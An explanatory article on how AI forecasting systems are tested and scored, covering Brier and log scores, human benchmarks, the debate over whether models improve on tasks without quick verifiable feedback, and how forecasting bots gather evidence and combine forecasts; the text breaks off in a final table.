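# Language Model Forecasting as a Test of Judgment Without Fast Feedback

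## Forecasting questions and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of putting numerical probabilities on events that have not happened yet, such as an election result, a court ruling or next month's unemployment rate. Forecasters do it by weighing evidence, usually without a fixed statistical formula, and psychologists have been checking their accuracy since the 1980s. In the early 2020s researchers began putting the same sort of question to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By October 2026 the best specialised AI forecasters stood a tenth of a point behind elite human forecasters on ForecastBench, a running comparison of people and AI systems, according to the economics writer Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

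That result bears on a dispute about what language models are good for. Developers train them heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. Nobody can check a forecast about a war or a lawsuit for weeks or years, and a common view is that models do poorly at tasks with such slow feedback. Forecasting can test this view because the answer eventually arrives, and neither the model nor the examiner has it beforehand.

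### A question, a deadline and a set of rules

Most predictions are too vague to score. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026) describes a conference where the psychologist Philip Tetlock complained that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. He says prominent experts are vague because they have little to gain from naming a number, since at best they tie and more often they risk their standing.

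A forecasting question specifies a future event, a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. For example, the forecasting website Metaculus asked "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems. On 4 March the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a supply chain risk. The designation excluded Anthropic from government contracts, and the company had gone to court. The question later resolved Yes, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. A question resolves when its answer is settled and forecasts can be scored.

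The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes, one for the Defense Department and one reaching federal agencies more broadly, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two different courts. The question could resolve No only if neither designation was in force on the day. *Anthropic vs USG* (2026), an analysis by a human contestant, shows how easily a forecaster can get this wrong. The contestant first assumed that either court could deal with both designations, and put the chance of Yes at 14%. Correcting that mistake raised it to 43% with the same approach. The contestant also gave a 91% chance that Anthropic would stay effectively locked out of government work even if the designation fell. The question therefore tracked a legal status, and a different question was needed to forecast whether Anthropic would get its government customers back.

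Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes resolution criteria as small print, and bettors who correctly predict an event can still lose money on a technicality. Sometimes the criteria fail to settle a question at all. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in that spring tournament.

A little over half of the tournament's questions were binary, meaning they resolved Yes or No. The others required either a choice among several options or a number, such as the average US petrol price for April 2026. Binary questions are the easiest to score by hand.

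### The Brier score, and why honesty pays

The most familiar score, the Brier score, goes back to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average of (f − o)² over all the questions, where f is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 on every question.

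Suppose that the true chance of an event is 80%. A forecaster who knows this might be tempted to say 95%, to look better when the event happens. The arithmetic goes against it:

| Stated probability | Cost if it happens | Cost if it does not | Average cost when the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
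| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

If the true probability of an event is p, the average penalty for a forecast of f is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters do best, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

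Some scores that look sensible are not proper. If the penalty is the gap between forecast and outcome rather than the square of that gap, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely has an expected penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, point out that the best strategy under linear scoring is always to say 0% or 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example with a fair die. If players earn points equal to the probability they gave to the actual result, six or not six, someone who puts the chance of a six at 5% averages 0.80 points a roll, while someone who gives the correct 17% averages 0.72.

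A good Brier score requires two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecast probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In the spring 2026 tournament, 33% of the binary questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who answered 33% on every one would have been perfectly calibrated without reading any of them, and would have scored about 0.22.

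Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* reports both calibration and discrimination for the platform's first AI tournament, held in the third quarter of 2024. When the team of bots (automated entrants with no human in the loop) forecast 29%, the event happened only 12% of the time. The professional human forecasters also overestimated in their highest group of forecasts, which centred on 83%, while 72% of those events happened. With only twenty-odd questions in that group, this is a miss of two or three questions. The professionals' forecasts averaged 36 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with 21 points for the bots. This gap in discrimination was the more serious problem for the bots, because a simple downward adjustment can correct a tendency to overestimate the chance of Yes but cannot supply missing knowledge.

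### From the Brier score to the Brier Index

Few people find squared probabilities intuitive, so in 2026 ForecastBench adopted a rescaled Brier score, the Brier Index, as its headline number. The Index is (1 − √Brier) × 100, and higher is better. A Brier score of 0.25 gives an Index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The superforecasters, the elite human group on ForecastBench, score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. Ordinary people average 62.8, which corresponds to about 0.138.

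A forecaster who gives 68.9% to each event that happens and 31.1% to each one that does not would score 68.9. The score is not the percentage of questions someone got right. A person who said 51% for everything that happened and 49% for everything that did not would be on the right side every time but would score only 51. Harford judges 68.9 to be a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience, which seems fair.

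The Index has one technical flaw. On a single question, it reduces to the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, so forecasters could improve their expected score by overstating their confidence. Kučinskas and colleagues at first described the Index as strictly proper, then published a correction in March 2026 after two readers caught the error. In their simulation with ten independent questions, the best strategy was already very close to honest forecasting. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions and averages the Brier scores before converting the average to the Index, so both measures give the same ranking.

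### Logarithmic and relative scores

Metaculus uses a different proper score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 100% on the right answer scores 0, and anything less scores below 0. In practice, the log score differs from the Brier score mainly at extreme probabilities. If a forecaster gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen, the log score is −4.6; at 99.9% it is −6.9. The Brier score barely changes, from 0.980 to 0.998. Metaculus prefers the log score for this sensitivity because it wants good forecasts of rare and consequential events.

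Relative scores compare forecasters who answered the same question. The Peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everybody else's, multiplied by 100. The head-to-head score makes the same comparison between two forecasters. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(a/b), where a and b are the probabilities they gave it, so it is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

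A single question can have a large effect on a tournament's average score. In September 2024, Metaculus asked whether China's youth unemployment rate for August would be greater than 18.0%. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports that the professionals put the chance at 6% and the bots at 62%. The rate had jumped to 17.1% in July. The professionals expected the usual seasonal decline, while the bots leaned towards a further rise. Caixin's *China's Urban Youth Unemployment Hits Record for Second Month* (2024) gives the official figure as 18.8%, a record for the second month running. The Brier penalty was 0.884 for the professionals and 0.144 for the bots. The bots' head-to-head score was 100 × ln(0.62/0.06), or about +234. Had the rate stayed at or below 18.0%, they would have scored about −91. Metaculus lists this question among the bots' biggest wins, so it is far from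 typical, but one such result shifts the average of a hundred-question tournament by more than two points.

Relative scores exist because raw scores from different sets of questions are a poor guide to who forecasts better. A forecaster who always knew the true probability would average a Brier score of about 0.02 on events with a 2% chance and 0.25 on coin flips, with the same skill in both cases. Harford contrasts a question about whether Scotland would declare independence by the end of the month, on which almost anybody can do well, with one about whether Vladimir Putin would be president of Russia at the end of 2030. ForecastBench's superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and today's models answer different ones, so comparing the two groups depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

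A weakness of relative scores is that they depend on who else is forecasting. Fifteen Peer points against bots are not equivalent to fifteen against the people on Metaculus's main site.

### The human yardsticks

Much of the field starts from Tetlock's research on expert predictions. In the 1980s he noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He collected checkable political and economic predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see whether they came true. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported that the specialists did barely better than random guessing.

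Some people did much better. In tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, Tetlock and his colleagues found a small group who were consistently accurate, many of them amateurs in the subjects they were forecasting. He named them superforecasters, and he and Dan Gardner described their habits in *Superforecasting* (2015). By his account, they think in probabilities, revise their views when evidence arrives and commit to specific numbers, and they have no inside information. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* puts most weight on open-mindedness, and suggests that subject experts can find it harder to be open-minded because they have invested in a particular story about their field.

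Pro forecasters are a separate group that Metaculus chooses and pays based on their records on its site. Each has forecast at least 176 questions that have since resolved, and the median Pro has forecast more than 900. Metaculus estimates that every current Pro has ranked in the top 0.1% of its users.

The public's forecasts are a much easier benchmark to match. For ForecastBench, researchers survey people with little or no forecasting experience and take the median answer to each question. Individual errors partly cancel in a median, so matching a crowd is harder than matching a typical member of it. On Metaculus, for example, the crowd median beats most of the forecasters who contribute to it, and it has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

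Prediction markets are another way to produce a crowd forecast. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 14 cents implies a probability of roughly 14%. In March 2026, Polymarket contracts on a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon before May traded at about that price. *Anthropic vs USG* gives a much lower probability, and a trader who agreed could have bet against the deal. Such bets move the market price towards what the available evidence supports.

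### Why a model cannot have memorised the answers

A question about the past may test only whether the answer was in a language model's training data. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. In principle, a question about 2023 is a fair test for a model whose cutoff falls before the end of that year.

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) note in *ForecastBench* that researchers usually estimate a model's training cutoff from the period its main training data covers, and the estimate may be off. Developers also train models further afterward, which can add later facts. Tests on questions that have already resolved have to guard against this and other forms of leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model.

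Live tournaments avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before anybody can know the answer. The Chinese unemployment question opened on 6 September 2024, closed the next day and resolved on the 20th. August had ended, but its unemployment figure was not yet public, so no training data could have contained it. Bots, like the human forecasters, could still search the news for July's figure and for commentary on the economy. The drawback is that forecasts can't be scored against the outcome until it is known. Some ForecastBench forecasts have a ten-year horizon, so that won't be possible until the mid-2030s.

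## The claim that models falter where answers cannot be checked

The argument that models will do poorly where feedback is slow is based on how developers train them. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from a method that requires grading every attempt. Nobody can readily grade a research direction, a business strategy or a policy decision, so on this view models should lag in those areas.

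### How training uses a check

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer takes a problem with a known answer, has the model attempt it many times, and runs a program that compares each final answer with the correct one. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as 1 if the answer in a response matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model to maximize the average reward.

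One common form of the method compares several attempts at the same problem. If three out of eight succeed, the adjustment makes the reasoning in those three more likely and that in the other five less likely. If all eight fail, they all earn 0, and the comparison gives no basis for adjusting the model. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will get at least one right answer in eight only about 8% of the time, so it learns very little from problems it almost always fails.

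By the end of 2025 this had become the major new stage of training, according to *2025 LLM Year in Review* by the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025). *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), had already stated as a general rule that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". A task suits training if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely match the solution's quality, and solutions can be given graded scores. A sudoku solution can be checked in a moment, whereas a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") is quick to propose but takes years to test.

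Forecasting meets some of Wei's criteria well. Written resolution rules settle what counts as right, the Brier score is continuous, and a single outcome can be used to score any number of forecasts at once. Forecasting does badly on speed, and also on noise, because a worse forecast can outscore a better one, whereas in arithmetic a wrong answer never outscores a right one. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 60%, the worse forecaster gets the better (lower) Brier score one time in five, when the event does not happen, by 0.36 to 0.64. The better forecaster leads by 0.04 a question on average, but the standard deviation of that lead is 0.16, so it takes about 64 independent questions of this kind before the average lead is twice its standard error.

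Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025) describes the same dependence in terms of practice. A model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Otherwise the skill has to come from imitation or from generalisation ("fingers crossed", in his words). He lists creative and strategic work among the tasks where progress is slower, along with tasks that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense, a description that fits forecasting a court ruling rather well.

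In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes a different argument, though people often group it with the claim about uncheckable answers. He describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel objects that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides, then another for the next small task. Jobs are full of such tasks, and people handle them with judgment and context they pick up at work. The biologist's answers could be checked, but building a check for every such task would cost too much.

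Patel refined this claim in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), arguing that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can replay it thousands of times in parallel. Anyone can check that an online order went through, but AI has learned to use websites more slowly than it has learned to code. He suggests this is partly because Amazon would block a thousand bots practising at its checkout. Building a company or winning a court case is harder still to replay, because each attempt depends on responses from the real world and may take years to produce a result.

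### No progress, or slower progress

The strong version of the claim is that models make no real progress on tasks whose answers cannot be checked. The weak version is that they improve on these tasks, but more slowly than on tasks with checkable answers.

Few writers on this subject hold the strong version of the claim. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes close to the weak version in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). His one small long-term doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel. He also said that models already show "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to ones that are hard to verify, but he did not quantify it.

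In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt compares the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete half the time. He estimates that this length is about 20 times greater for tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than for the tasks that the evaluator METR uses. He thinks taste and judgment are improving "substantially slower" than the general ability to carry out tasks. He tentatively suggests that taste comes mainly from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, unless developers also train on the subject directly. When he tried to automate small safety research projects, the models' poor judgment was the biggest obstacle.

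Greenblatt adds that being able to check answers helps both in training and when the model is at work, because it can then test and repair its own output. He suspects that losing the second kind of help causes the larger drop in performance. Forecasting lacks that help, since a developer can score last year's forecasts but a model working on a live question cannot test whether 30% is right. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested another explanation for the gap, that these big software jobs are easy to split among workers who know little about the whole. If that is the main cause, a gap between software and judgment is weaker evidence about the effect of missing rewards than it seems.

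Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, attributes the unevenness of models partly to what is verifiable and partly to what the laboratories care about. He believes GPT-4 played better chess than its predecessor largely because OpenAI had added chess games to the training data. He also says almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to models acquiring taste.

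Yin and colleagues tested how skills carry over by training copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the type of prompt and reward. Training on mathematics with an automatic check raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, from 26.5% to 64.2%. This counts against the strong version of the claim, because the training did not reward conversation. However, some of the gain may reflect a raw model learning to give complete answers.

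Training on chat prompts brought the win rate to 79.4%, with rewards from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. Another model, which had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 65.0%. This fits the weak version of the claim, which predicts that more checkable practice would not close the gap. Yet the chat-trained copy also solved 79.2% of a set of mathematics problems without being rewarded for correct answers, against 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics. An exact check may therefore be less essential than the claim assumes, at least for a model this small. However, another language model judged the conversations, and producing responses it prefers is quite different from correctly forecasting the course of a war.

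The evidence of a shortfall is more direct for research taste, the judgment of which problems and methods are worth pursuing. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, collected more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents running on six language models and compared them with the work of human researchers in four areas. The agents reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature that researchers cited, and 18% at matching their ideas. Most proposals whose ideas no human paper shared were probably weaker rather than more original, since experts rated them lowest in a blinded review. However, the study compares agents with humans at only one point in time, so it doesn't test the weak version of the claim, which is about how fast models improve.

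### Progress that a pass mark hides

Someone who only checks whether a model's work is good enough to use may see no progress for years while the work gets steadily better. In August 2026 a researcher illustrated this by giving 12 language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at reproducing a 2018 experiment by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei on debate as a way of supervising AI. In that experiment, a small neural network acts as the judge and has to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two automated debaters take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. A correct program has to train the judge and run the debate, with each side searching ahead for its best moves.

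The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met. GPT-3 soon got lost. GPT-3.5 defined the digit classifier properly but made other conceptual mistakes, and GPT-4 still got both the judge and the debate wrong. A later model, o1, built a genuine debate in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but contained slips such as a missing minus sign, which turned the contest between the debaters into cooperation. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

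Graded pass or fail, nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so the ability seems to arrive all at once, but the number of requirements met rises from GPT-3.5 onwards. The researcher argues that the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning in 2023, because all the attempts were so bad that a check could hardly have told them apart. The same problem arises when eight attempts all earn 0. The obstacle was the quality of the attempts, and it went away as models improved.

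This is only a partly convincing reply to the claim. It shows that a pass mark can conceal steady improvement, and anyone who judges research taste by asking "would I use this idea?" is applying a pass mark. But the task is mostly programming, which developers train models to do with automatic checks more heavily than almost any other skill, and someone could write the 14 requirements because the right answer was already known. Nobody has such a list for a good research agenda. Forecasting at least avoids the problem with pass marks, since a Brier score can record an improvement from poor to mediocre.

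### Three properties that "hard to verify" runs together

*9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* (2026) compares the split between easy- and hard-to-verify tasks to a split between ravens and all other birds. In both cases, the second group contains many different kinds. For forecasting, it helps to ask whether anyone ever checks the answer, how long the check takes, and whether past answers can be used for training. These three questions can have different answers within a single task.

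| Task | Does a check ever come? | How long does it take? | Can past answers serve in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a competition mathematics problem | Yes | Seconds | Yes |
| Forecasting next month's unemployment rate | Yes | Weeks | Yes, if the developer hides later information |
| Managing an election campaign | Partly: the result is public, but not which decisions produced it | Months | Poorly, because nobody can rerun the campaign |
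| Judging whether a rejected policy would have worked better | No | Never | No |

The delay in forecasting applies only to new questions. A developer with thousands of old questions whose outcomes are known can score a model's answers immediately. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. *Future-as-Label* (2026) distinguishes such training from training on mathematics and coding because outcomes take a long time to arrive and the model has no control over them.

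That lack of control makes forecasts easier to test. A forecast about an election doesn't normally change the result, so researchers can score a thousand forecasts against one election. Advice to a candidate is meant to change the result, so testing a thousand pieces of advice would take a thousand campaigns. Forecasting is therefore grindable in Patel's sense, but many of the decisions that forecasts are supposed to inform are not. A model that forecasts well after practice on old questions has succeeded at a task whose answers can be checked.

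Some judgments that seem uncheckable can also be made partly checkable. For example, researchers have turned parts of research taste into forecasting questions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicts which of two competing ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. In a test of generalisation, it was right 63.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembles 11,488 such pairs with known winners, enough to train on.

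*TasteVal* (2026) includes a test in which models predict an experiment's score from its description. A researcher who can do this can reserve computing time for experiments whose results are uncertain. Even in this test, the check is noisy, because two correct implementations of the same description can score differently. None of the three tests measures judgment about whether a benchmark was worth improving, which is also part of taste.

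### What forecasting results would have to show

Good forecasts from a model that never practised forecasting would be enough to damage the strong version. The weak version is about speed, so testing it also requires a comparison with progress in mathematics and code over the same period. For either purpose, a high place on a leaderboard is not enough. Five conditions matter:

1. The accuracy has to be real. Models should match strong human forecasters under a proper score, with no leakage and enough questions for luck to average out. Beating those humans clearly is a further step, and one that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted AI will not take on geopolitical events.

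2. It has to be independent of market prices. A system that finds a contract trading at 14 cents and answers 14% has borrowed the judgment of the traders. Better evidence comes from questions without a market, or from forecasts that improve on the price.

3. The gains have to appear without direct training on forecasting. If developers rewarded a model for accuracy on thousands of resolved questions, its improvement is what believers in the claim would expect.

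4. Search alone must not explain the gains. A system may improve because it finds the relevant article, with no better idea of what to make of it. Testers can separate the two by giving different models the same articles. In *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* (2026), a developer who trained models on fixed summaries of the news found that accuracy levelled off at a point that depended on the length of the summary. Information can thus limit a score however good the judgment is.

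5. The skill has to carry over to questions that nobody ever checks. This is the hardest condition to test, because those questions have no outcomes to score. Testers can try kinds of question far from any the model has practised, or ask experts to rate its judgments without knowing who made them, as Zhong and colleagues did with research proposals. Experts can share a mistake, however, and any question with an outcome to score may be unlike the rest in exactly the way that matters.

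## How a forecasting system turns a question into a probability

In spring 2025, Metaculus asked the bots in its tournament whether the reference website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July. President Trump had ordered the change from "Gulf of Mexico" in January, and Google Maps had already switched its label. Murphy later ran the question five times through an experimental forecasting system and described one run step by step in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). The five forecasts averaged 57%. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time, so the average was on the wrong side of 50%, though one run had come down to 28% for a good reason.

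A forecasting system is a language model plus the code around it, which developers call scaffolding or a harness. The scaffolding fetches information, prompts the model and combines its answers. Some systems have very little scaffolding. For its ForecastBench entry, the AI company xAI gave its Grok model the question and some search tools, generated eight forecasts and averaged them. Cassi, another ForecastBench entrant, and GreeneiBot2, a bot from Metaculus's tournaments, do more at every stage.

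### Gathering evidence

Cassi, the top AI system on ForecastBench in July 2026, starts by splitting the question into sub-questions and writing search queries for them. For the WorldAtlas question, useful sub-questions would be whether the site had changed the name anywhere yet, how it produces its maps and how often it redraws them. Cassi sends its queries to the search service Tavily, then discards irrelevant or outdated results. In the version that the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes, two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, then made the forecasts. By July the company behind Cassi had refined how the system gathers and organises information but kept the overall design, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

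GreeneiBot2, the winner of Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, queries the news service AskNews, two Perplexity search models and GPT-5 with web search in parallel, while another component opens the web pages that will settle the question, takes screenshots and has a model read them. The screenshots would help with WorldAtlas, where the deciding evidence is a picture of a map. This account comes from the bot's builder, and Metaculus reports it without endorsing any part of it as the reason the bot won.

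A system can write all its search queries at the start, or it can choose each one based on what the last search found. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the second way and reports that search quality and forecast quality are closely related. Metaculus (2026), a synthesis of 11 of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, adds that removing search from that system made its Brier score 3.6 times as high in a live test. The test had only 64 questions, all with market prices, so the searches may have found other people's odds as well as news. The benefit is less clear in Metaculus's spring tournament, where eleven bots used the same older model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research setups. The bot with AskNews scored higher than the one with no research, but their confidence intervals overlapped.

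*Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026), an interview study of prize-winning bot builders, describes a case that shows what good research can do. One question concerned the number of "Freedom Cities" on a website. A bot that finished in the top five took an image of the page and counted 29 dots. It found that the page dated from 2022, looked up the author on LinkedIn and worked out that he had left the organisation at about the time the updates stopped. It concluded that probably nobody had changed the page, and gave 29 a probability of 90%.

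Many bots can't reach the best data. Builders told Dhawka and colleagues that it often sits in interactive dashboards that search engines do not index, or behind restrictions on automated access. One builder gave the example of plywood prices at Home Depot. Bots also lose details when one model summarises another's summary. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, a builder who had spent a lot of time on prompts says the bot made many of its mistakes because it didn't have the latest figure.

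### From evidence to a number

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened before. The hard part is choosing the reference class, the set of events that count as similar. In the WorldAtlas run, Murphy's system started at 50% and dropped to 5% after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then found the executive order and the change at Google Maps, and rose to 65%. It stayed there through seven more steps of searching, even though the last search indicated that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images. The model connected this with the old-fashioned look of the site's image addresses only when it came to submit an answer. At that point it in effect changed its reference class from renamed places to neglected web pages. It reasoned that sites like this take one to three years to update their maps, and submitted 28%.

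Metaculus's own bots follow a much simpler procedure. They search for news once and then pass everything to a language model with a fixed prompt, which has stayed largely the same since 2024. The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview and supplies the question, its background and resolution rules, the news summary and the date. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down:

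- how much time is left before the answer is known;
- what the outcome would be if nothing changed;
- one way the question could resolve No;
- one way it could resolve Yes.

The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. On the WorldAtlas question, this would have pushed the forecast in the right direction, toward No, because the map had the old name on it and a Yes required someone to change it.

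A formula could in principle do the weighing instead. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of Yes by how much more likely the new evidence is if the answer is Yes than if it is No. Murphy tried this by having a model rate, from 0 to 10, how typical each batch of search results would be if the answer were Yes and if it were No, then calculating the probability from the ratings. On 80 questions, the best version scored a Brier Index of 65.7, worse than the 70.4 the model scored when it read the same evidence and simply stated a new probability. Murphy had tuned the formula on those same 80 questions, which should have raised its score. The ratings therefore did not capture how the model weighs evidence informally.

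### Combining several forecasts

The same model can give quite different answers to the same question because early search results steer each run differently. Most systems therefore make several forecasts and combine them. Suppose the five WorldAtlas forecasts were 28%, 50%, 60%, 67% and 80%. The four higher figures are invented, but the set matches the average and spread Murphy reports.

| Forecast | Probability of Yes | Brier penalty, given that the answer was No |
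|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five | 57% | 0.325 |
| Median of the five | 60% | 0.360 |
| The sceptical run alone | 28% | 0.078 |
| A run picked at random | Varies | 0.355 on average |

Under the Brier score, the mean does better on average than a randomly picked run whenever the runs disagree. Its penalty equals the average penalty of the individual forecasts minus their variance, here 0.355 − 0.031 = 0.324. The median can do worse than a random pick, and does slightly worse in this example because it ignores how far the sceptic's forecast was below the others.

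The median is safer than the mean when the outlier is a mistake. Bots sometimes get the date wrong and treat a future event as having already happened. If four runs give 10%, 12%, 15% and 18%, and a fifth makes this error and gives 95%, the mean is 30% and the median is 15%. Metaculus takes the median when it combines bots into a team on binary questions. Neither method distinguishes an outlier caused by an error from one based on important information that the other runs missed.

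Cassi tries to make that distinction by having another language model analyse the reasoning behind the forecasts and produce a final forecast. *AIA Forecaster* describes a similar supervisor, which reconciles forecasts that disagree. The evidence for this step is mixed. In preliminary tests, Murphy found that a method modelled on that supervisor did worse than a plain average. One builder in Metaculus's collection of advice had Claude Opus combine the forecasts, then switched it off because it was not reliably better than the median.

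Averaging more forecasts helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If the errors of any two forecasts have correlation ρ, averaging n of them multiplies the variance of the error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With a correlation of 0.6, five forecasts reduce the variance to 68% of its original level and ten reduce it to 64%, but it stays above 60% however many are averaged. Nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring tournament, includes Grok because Grok's errors overlap less with those of the other models.

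Metaculus also tested how many bots to combine. Against the professional forecasters, the top bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The four-bot team did best, but the differences among these small teams were within the noise. Results got worse beyond ten bots and levelled off at around fifty. Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so each new bot was weaker than the last, and the decline shows the effect of diluting good forecasts with bad ones. It doesn't show that running one good system twenty times would do harm.

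Some builders adjust the combined number once more before submitting it. A common adjustment is to cap forecasts at, say, 98%. Under Metaculus's logarithmic scoring, a bot that would otherwise have forecast 99.9% then scores about 2 points lower when it is right and about 300 points higher when it is wrong. The cap raises the average score if such forecasts are wrong more than about once in 160 times. Another adjustment, Platt scaling, fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to correct consistent over- or underconfidence. In data from early 2025, Metaculus found that this improved bots' Brier scores on binary questions by 0.016. Murphy found no clear gain with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

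### How much the scaffolding is worth

Metaculus has estimated that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The estimate comes from its autumn 2025 tournament, in which the top five bots with scaffolding beat a plain GPT-5 baseline by 5 to 11 Peer points per question. Metaculus had found that leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month with the scaffolding held fixed. Dividing the bots' lead by that monthly rate gives a range of about six to twelve months, with a midpoint of nine.

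Metaculus published the estimate on 16 May 2026, but it is based on a 2025 tournament, and both GPT-5 and the scaffolds used then are now old. The estimate is probably also exaggerated, because Metaculus picked the five bots for finishing at the top, and bots at the top of a noisy ranking have usually had some luck.

Metaculus's own simple bots have fallen in the rankings, which suggests that scaffolding has become more valuable. The best of them came first in early 2025 and second of 96 the following quarter. The best unmodified one came 14th of 134 in autumn 2025, and the best came 18th of 173 in spring 2026. However, some of the fall may be due to older models, because Metaculus kept its bots unchanged throughout the spring season while other builders could switch to newer ones. Its best spring entry ran GPT-5.1, whereas nine of the ten highest-placed builders who answered a survey had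 used GPT-5.4.

FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a controlled comparison that holds the model constant. The company, which sells forecasts, ran the same models with the same prompts through its own harness and through the model vendors' harnesses, on 1,907 resolved questions. GPT-5.5 did better in its vendor's harness by 0.009 on a Brier-like scale, at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant difference at high reasoning effort and did slightly worse in its vendor's harness at maximum effort. Murphy saw a similar pattern when he made models keep running notes of the evidence for and against, which raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier Index by 3 points but did not help GPT-5.4. A single estimate of how many months of model progress scaffolding is worth hides a lot of this variation.

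Surveys of bot builders might be expected to show which parts matter. After the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus heard from 39 developers, 29 of them prize winners, and concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model. Winners made about 28 calls to a language model per question, against 7 for the others, and 86% of winners combined several forecasts. Then came the spring survey, in Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, and the most promising habits stopped predicting success:

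| Practice | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping extreme forecasts | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
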